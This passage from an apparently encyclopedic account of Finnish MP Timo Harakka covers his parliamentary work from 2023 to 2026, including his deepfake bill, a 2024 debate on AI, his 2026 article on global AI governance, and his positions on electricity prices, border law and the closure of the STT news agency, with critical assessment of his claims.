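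Mäkinen pointed out that the book offers little explanation of trust, even though the trust economy is named after it. Citizens can have open and compatible systems without knowing who will hold their data or what will happen if that body misuses it. Nikunen cited research in which participants in data workshops said they would like a public service organisation to look after their data. Researchers have also developed ideas for public service platforms and algorithms. Nikunen was surprised that Harakka, who looked for alternatives in decentralised networks and blockchains, had so little to say about public service media such as Yle, his former employer.

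## In parliament since 2023

### From Uusimaa to Helsinki

In the parliamentary election of 2 April 2023, Harakka ran in Helsinki, his native city, instead of the Uusimaa district, and won a seat. The Uusimaa voters who had elected him twice could no longer vote for him, and Helsinki had 23 seats to Uusimaa's 37.

The SDP's share of the vote rose from 17.7 to 19.9 percent in the 2023 election, but the National Coalition Party (20.8 percent) and the Finns Party (20.1 percent) finished ahead of it. Petteri Orpo of the National Coalition Party formed a government with the Finns Party and two smaller parties, and the SDP, including Harakka, moved from government into opposition. Sanna Marin stepped down as SDP leader, and Antti Lindtman succeeded her in September.

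Harakka became vice-chair of the Committee for the Future in June 2023 and an alternate on the Foreign Affairs Committee in September, according to the Parliament of Finland. He returned to the Grand Committee in September 2024 and joined the Economic Affairs Committee a year later. He is also vice-chair of the Finnish delegation to the Asia–Europe Parliamentary Partnership, a forum for members of parliament from the two continents.

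The Committee for the Future has less formal power than most committees because it does not normally handle bills. Its main duty is to prepare parliament's reply to the report on the future that the government presents once per term. It can also hear experts, commission studies and give opinions to other committees. The post lets Harakka draw attention to a subject, but he needs the government or another committee to change a law.

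According to DIGITAL SME's speaker biography, *Member of the Finnish Parliament Timo Harakka*, he is also a member of the Quantum Council of IQM, a Finnish company that builds quantum computers, and of the advisory board of AI Finland, a network that promotes the use of AI. These advisory roles keep him informed about the technology industry, but they also tie him to organisations that can gain from public spending on technology, which he votes on.

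### The deepfake bill

On 1 March 2024 Harakka and 16 other members proposed criminal penalties for spreading deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. The signatories came from five parties and included two members of the prime minister's National Coalition Party.

Identity theft has been a crime in Finland since 2015, but the only penalty is a fine, and prosecutors can bring charges only if the victim asks them to. In *Lakialoite laiksi rikoslain 38 luvun muuttamisesta*, Harakka (2024) argued that the law was too weak for fakes meant to influence voters, because they harm democracy as well as the person shown. He proposed a new offence of aggravated identity theft, punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison, which prosecutors could pursue without the victim's request.

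The offender would have to try to deceive a large or unlimited group, meaning at least hundreds of people, and the court would have to find the act aggravated as a whole. Someone who spread another person's fake in order to deceive, or sent it to a newspaper hoping it would be published, could also be guilty. The offence could cover investment scams that use a celebrity's face.

Because the bill builds on the existing offence, it protects only real people who suffer more than minor harm from the misuse of their identity. It would not cover a fake video of a riot or of a nonexistent witness, though such a video could mislead voters just as well. Harakka also mentioned hostile states among those who spread such material, but Finnish courts can rarely reach people who work for them abroad.

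Parliament discussed the bill for about ten minutes on 14 March, in Harakka's absence. Joona Räsänen and Niina Malm of the SDP supported it, and Pauli Kiuru of the National Coalition Party was sympathetic, according to the official record of parliament (Eduskunta), *Lagmotion med förslag till lag om ändring av 38 kap. i strafflagen* (2024). Parliament then sent the bill to the Legal Affairs Committee.

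In September 2024 Harakka said he still hoped the bill would move forward. It was unlikely to advance from the start, because Finnish committees seldom report on members' own bills unless at least 100 members have signed them. Unfinished bills lapse at the next election, in April 2027.

### The topical debate on AI

On 21 May 2024, Harakka and 40 other members from seven parties requested a topical debate on AI, which is held in plenary without a bill or a vote. Twenty-seven of the signatories were Social Democrats. Five were from the Finns Party, including Joakim Vigelius, the chair of the Committee for the Future, and only one was from the National Coalition Party.

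In the request, *Keskustelualoite tekoälystä Suomen tulevaisuuden menestystekijänä ja yhteiskunnallisten haasteiden aiheuttajana*, Harakka (2024) wrote that elected politicians had not offered solutions to the main questions about AI. He asked how Finland should respond to job losses, how to stop a few large platforms from controlling data, and how to protect citizens from discrimination by algorithms. He also asked what chance there was of an international treaty system for AI safety, a question he returned to in 2026.

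Parliament held the debate on 17 September 2024 and set aside an hour for it. Harakka opened with a five-minute speech. He said the debate was overdue, since ChatGPT had come out almost two years earlier.

He first described the benefits that leading economies expected from AI. He then discussed the threats, starting with disinformation. He said that lies online had stirred up violence in Britain that summer and that convincing fake videos could ruin elections and careers. The next threat was the concentration of power in the American platforms and China, which he called the "casino" and the "barracks". Six American companies had a combined market value of more than €14 trillion, which he compared to 13 percent of world GDP.

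The comparison is a little misleading. Market value reflects all the profits investors expect in the future, while GDP measures one year's output, so the six companies did not produce 13 percent of the world's output. Harakka also said that a single AI model could require computing power worth tens of billions of euros, which was a high figure for 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Harakka's figure was closer to the cost of the largest data centres companies were then planning.

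Harakka joked that Europe's position was so desperate that it had to resort to cooperation. He wanted the public and private sectors to work together, as they had on LUMI, a supercomputer in the northern town of Kajaani that Finland shares with other European countries. Developers had used it to train Viking, a language model for the Nordic languages. He said Finland could become a "small superpower" in AI if it acted wisely.

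However, the American chipmaker AMD had bought Silo AI, the Finnish company that helped develop Viking, a month earlier. A public supercomputer helps European companies build models, but it does not stop American firms from buying those companies. Olga Oinas-Panuma of the Centre Party raised the general problem in the debate and asked the government to help successful digital companies stay Finnish.

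Harakka ended by calling AI more a political challenge than a technological one. He argued that because it takes a lot of money and electricity, societies have to choose whether to use it for more addictive cat videos or for solving climate change.

### Two other views of Finland's position

Mika Lintilä of the Centre Party, who had started Finland's first AI strategy as a minister in 2017, thanked Harakka but had a different aim for the country. He said Finland would never be a leading AI country because it lacked the money, but should aim to be among the best at applying AI, according to Eduskunta's *Debattinitiativ om artificiell intelligens som en framgångsfaktor och orsak till samhälleliga utmaningar* (2024). He considered AI the best available tool for raising productivity, but thought progress had stalled and companies were waiting for clear direction from the government.

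The sums mentioned in the debate support Lintilä. Sari Multala, the minister of science and culture, said the government had reserved €250 million for upgrading LUMI. That is a large sum for Finland but less than a hundredth of the tens of billions Harakka had mentioned.

Still, Harakka gave a good reason for Finland to develop some AI of its own. In his closing reply, he compared AI to a funfair mirror that enlarges the biases in its data. He therefore wanted developers to train models in Finnish and on Nordic culture and democratic values. Multala agreed. A country can do this without building the world's most powerful model.

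Sinuhe Wallinheimo of the National Coalition Party thought the EU was probably regulating AI too much and losing competitiveness. He wanted Finland and Henna Virkkunen to review the AI Act. The Commission president had proposed Virkkunen as commissioner for technology that day. Multala also doubted that regulation could solve the problems, because it always lags behind the technology. Tuula Haatainen, Harakka's successor as minister of employment, welcomed the act.

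Harakka had opened by asking whether AI needed regulation and, if so, what kind, but his only answer was his deepfake bill. He did not mention the AI Act. Wallinheimo's view later gained support in Brussels, where the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

The debate ended without a decision, as topical debates do. Harakka said that a shared will had clearly formed. The members agreed that AI mattered and that Finland should use it, but disagreed on how strictly to regulate it and where to find the money.

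### The G7 survey

Harakka built his speech around a survey of the G7 countries. He said each country could choose five benefits of AI from a list. All seven chose productivity and innovation, followed by better healthcare and then solving climate change, but none chose ending hunger and poverty.

His description matches a questionnaire in the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). In a 2023 statement based on that report, G7 ministers listed the four benefits in the same order as Harakka. He put disinformation first among the risks, while they listed transparency before it. The ministers did not say their list was a ranking.

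Harakka left out two facts that weaken his argument. He called the survey recent, but the report was a year old and described the first half of 2023. The questionnaire also covered only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A government could reasonably doubt that generative AI would end hunger and still expect a lot from other kinds of AI in farming.

Each government had only five choices, so it could care about poverty and still leave it out. In the debate, Aleksi Jäntti of the National Coalition Party said that the economy pays for help to the worst-off, so choosing productivity does not mean ignoring them.

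### The 2026 article on global AI governance

Two years later Harakka took up the question of an international agreement in *Tekoälyn globaali hallinta on mahdollinen* ("Global Governance of AI Is Possible"), an opinion article for *Suomen Kuvalehti*, the news weekly he used to write columns for (Harakka, 2026). He sorted recent efforts into agreements between companies, programmes of Western countries, summits, and worldwide initiatives, and thought all of them had fallen short.

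Harakka wrote that the large platforms had made a "moral agreement" at a lunch with President Trump, and that nobody enforces it. He asked why Chinese companies would slow down when the agreement improved their position. He also wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for "pausing" the development of AI models until their safety could be guaranteed, and that the heads of other large companies had joined his call.

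Harakka was right about the support but overstated the demand, perhaps because he confused "pacing" with "pausing". In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

**Western countries.** The OECD has worked on AI rules the longest, according to Harakka, and also does preparatory work for the G7. But the G7 has tried to exclude China from its trusted partners, and he considered an international agreement without China worthless. "Worthless" is too strong, because American companies make the most capable models, and an agreement that covered only those companies would still cover the systems that worry people most. It would be hard to sustain, though, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

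Harakka praised the British prime minister Rishi Sunak for inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, where leaders discussed dangers that the wider public noticed only three years later. He wrote that the project collapsed in Paris in February 2025, when its founders, the United States and Britain, withdrew from the declaration, but the two countries had never signed it. China did sign, so the difficulty in Paris was on the Western side. Harakka attended the fourth summit, in India in 2026, and found that product demonstrations had replaced safety as the focus.

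Harakka called the United Nations slow. He wrote that its scientific panel on AI would first meet in 2027 and that the panel's recommendations would not be binding. He was right about the panel's powers but appears to have been wrong about the timetable. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, appointed its 40 members in February 2026 and planned the first international discussion of their work for July 2026 in Geneva. Harakka also wrote that a UN summit in 2024 had adopted *Governing AI for Humanity*, but that was an expert group's report. The summit adopted a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact.

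### The ITU as an opening

Harakka saw one small opening for international cooperation on AI in the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Trump administration had rejected 66 international institutions as contrary to American interests, but not the ITU. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is an American whose election Harakka had supported as a minister. China and its allies are active members. Harakka therefore thought the ITU could produce common definitions and strengthen supervision of AI if countries really wanted it to.

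The ITU brings the United States and China together, unlike most of the other efforts. But most of its technical standards are voluntary until a country writes them into law, so Harakka's objection to the UN panel also applies to the ITU. The ITU also has little experience checking whether products are safe. Its standards mainly ensure that equipment from different countries works together.

The ITU has binding treaties, for example on radio frequencies, but governments have to agree to them. In 2012 it tried to update its treaty on international telecommunications at a conference in Dubai. The United States and most European countries refused to sign, partly because they feared the new text would give governments more control over the internet. An AI treaty would raise the same fear, with more at stake.

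Harakka himself was not very hopeful. He wrote that people who follow AI initiatives risk becoming cynical, and that humanity might need a catastrophe to wake up. In his view, everyone would agree that cooperation was necessary if the catastrophe was limited enough, but a larger one would create far worse problems than the state of international institutions.

This was a gloomy prediction, not a wish, and history only partly supports it. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Covid-19 was a far larger disaster, but governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. A shared disaster can speed up an agreement, but governments that distrust each other may still draw different lessons.

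### Electricity, the eastern border and STT

Harakka also took positions on three domestic questions in the autumn of 2026. *Demokraatti*, a magazine linked to the SDP, reported on all three.

In September he called for a price guarantee for household electricity, so that data centres and other large new users would not push up people's bills. According to Demokraatti's *Kansanedustaja vaatii sähkön hintaa suojaavaa lakimuutosta* (2026), he said planned investments would raise total consumption by only about 5 percent, but he wanted to be sure they did not cause or worsen price spikes. The concern is reasonable, because on a cold, windless day, when most power plants are already running, a small rise in demand can raise the price sharply.

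Harakka wanted to add a price limit to the electricity market act, which the government was revising. As the market price approached the limit, the authorities would act to reduce demand or increase supply. They could, for instance, require large users to switch to their own backup power, which would have to be emission-free. He pointed out that the spot price is known about a day in advance, so producers and consumers would have time to react.

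The plan's timing is a weakness, because the auction that sets the spot price is over by the time the price is public. If a data centre then switches to backup power, households with spot-price contracts still pay the published price. To lower that price, large users would have to reduce their bids before the auction closes. Many data centres also rely on diesel generators, which would not meet Harakka's emissions requirement.

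In October Harakka said he would support the government's proposal to extend the border security law to the end of 2028. The law lets Finland keep its eastern border closed, including to asylum seekers, if Russia sends migrants there to put pressure on the country. Until then, he and five other Social Democrats had voted against the law every time since 2024, with the parliamentary group's permission.

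He explained that the EU was not about to produce a common solution and that parliament had to decide within weeks, Demokraatti reported. He kept his legal objection, saying in the same statement that a border country left on its own has to break human rights treaties and EU law. He also wanted parliament to be able to overturn or change a government decision to apply the law, as it could with restrictions during the pandemic. His reversal brought him into line with the SDP, whose congress had backed an extension that spring.

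On 29 October the Finnish news agency STT announced that it would close its news and picture services in March 2027. STT expected 89 jobs to disappear, and another 30 people would lose fixed-term or freelance contracts. Harakka, a former Yle journalist, wrote, "The nation's shared reality cracks a little more," according to Demokraatti's *STT:n uutistoiminta päättyy* (2026).

He had used the same idea two years earlier in the text of his AI speech, *Puhe Eduskunnan ajankohtaiskeskusteluun tekoälystä* (Harakka, 2024). In the version he sent to the press, he wrote that a common will becomes impossible when shared reality blurs, but he left the line out when he spoke in parliament.

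Harakka proposed that a foundation take over STT's work, on the model of the Finnish Cultural Foundation, which dates from the late 1930s. He said that Finland was much poorer in 1939 and should not accept becoming poorer intellectually now. Lulu Ranne of the Finns Party, the minister of transport and communications, blamed the closure on changes in the media industry. She said that the owners had not agreed on how to develop the company and that there was too little demand for its services.

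A foundation could keep a news agency going without a profit, but it would need a lot of capital. If 89 employees cost €60,000 each, wages would be about €5.3 million a year. At an annual return of 4 percent, the foundation would need more than €130 million to cover wages alone. Ranne's point about demand would also apply, because a news agency reaches the public mainly through the newspapers and broadcasters that use its stories.
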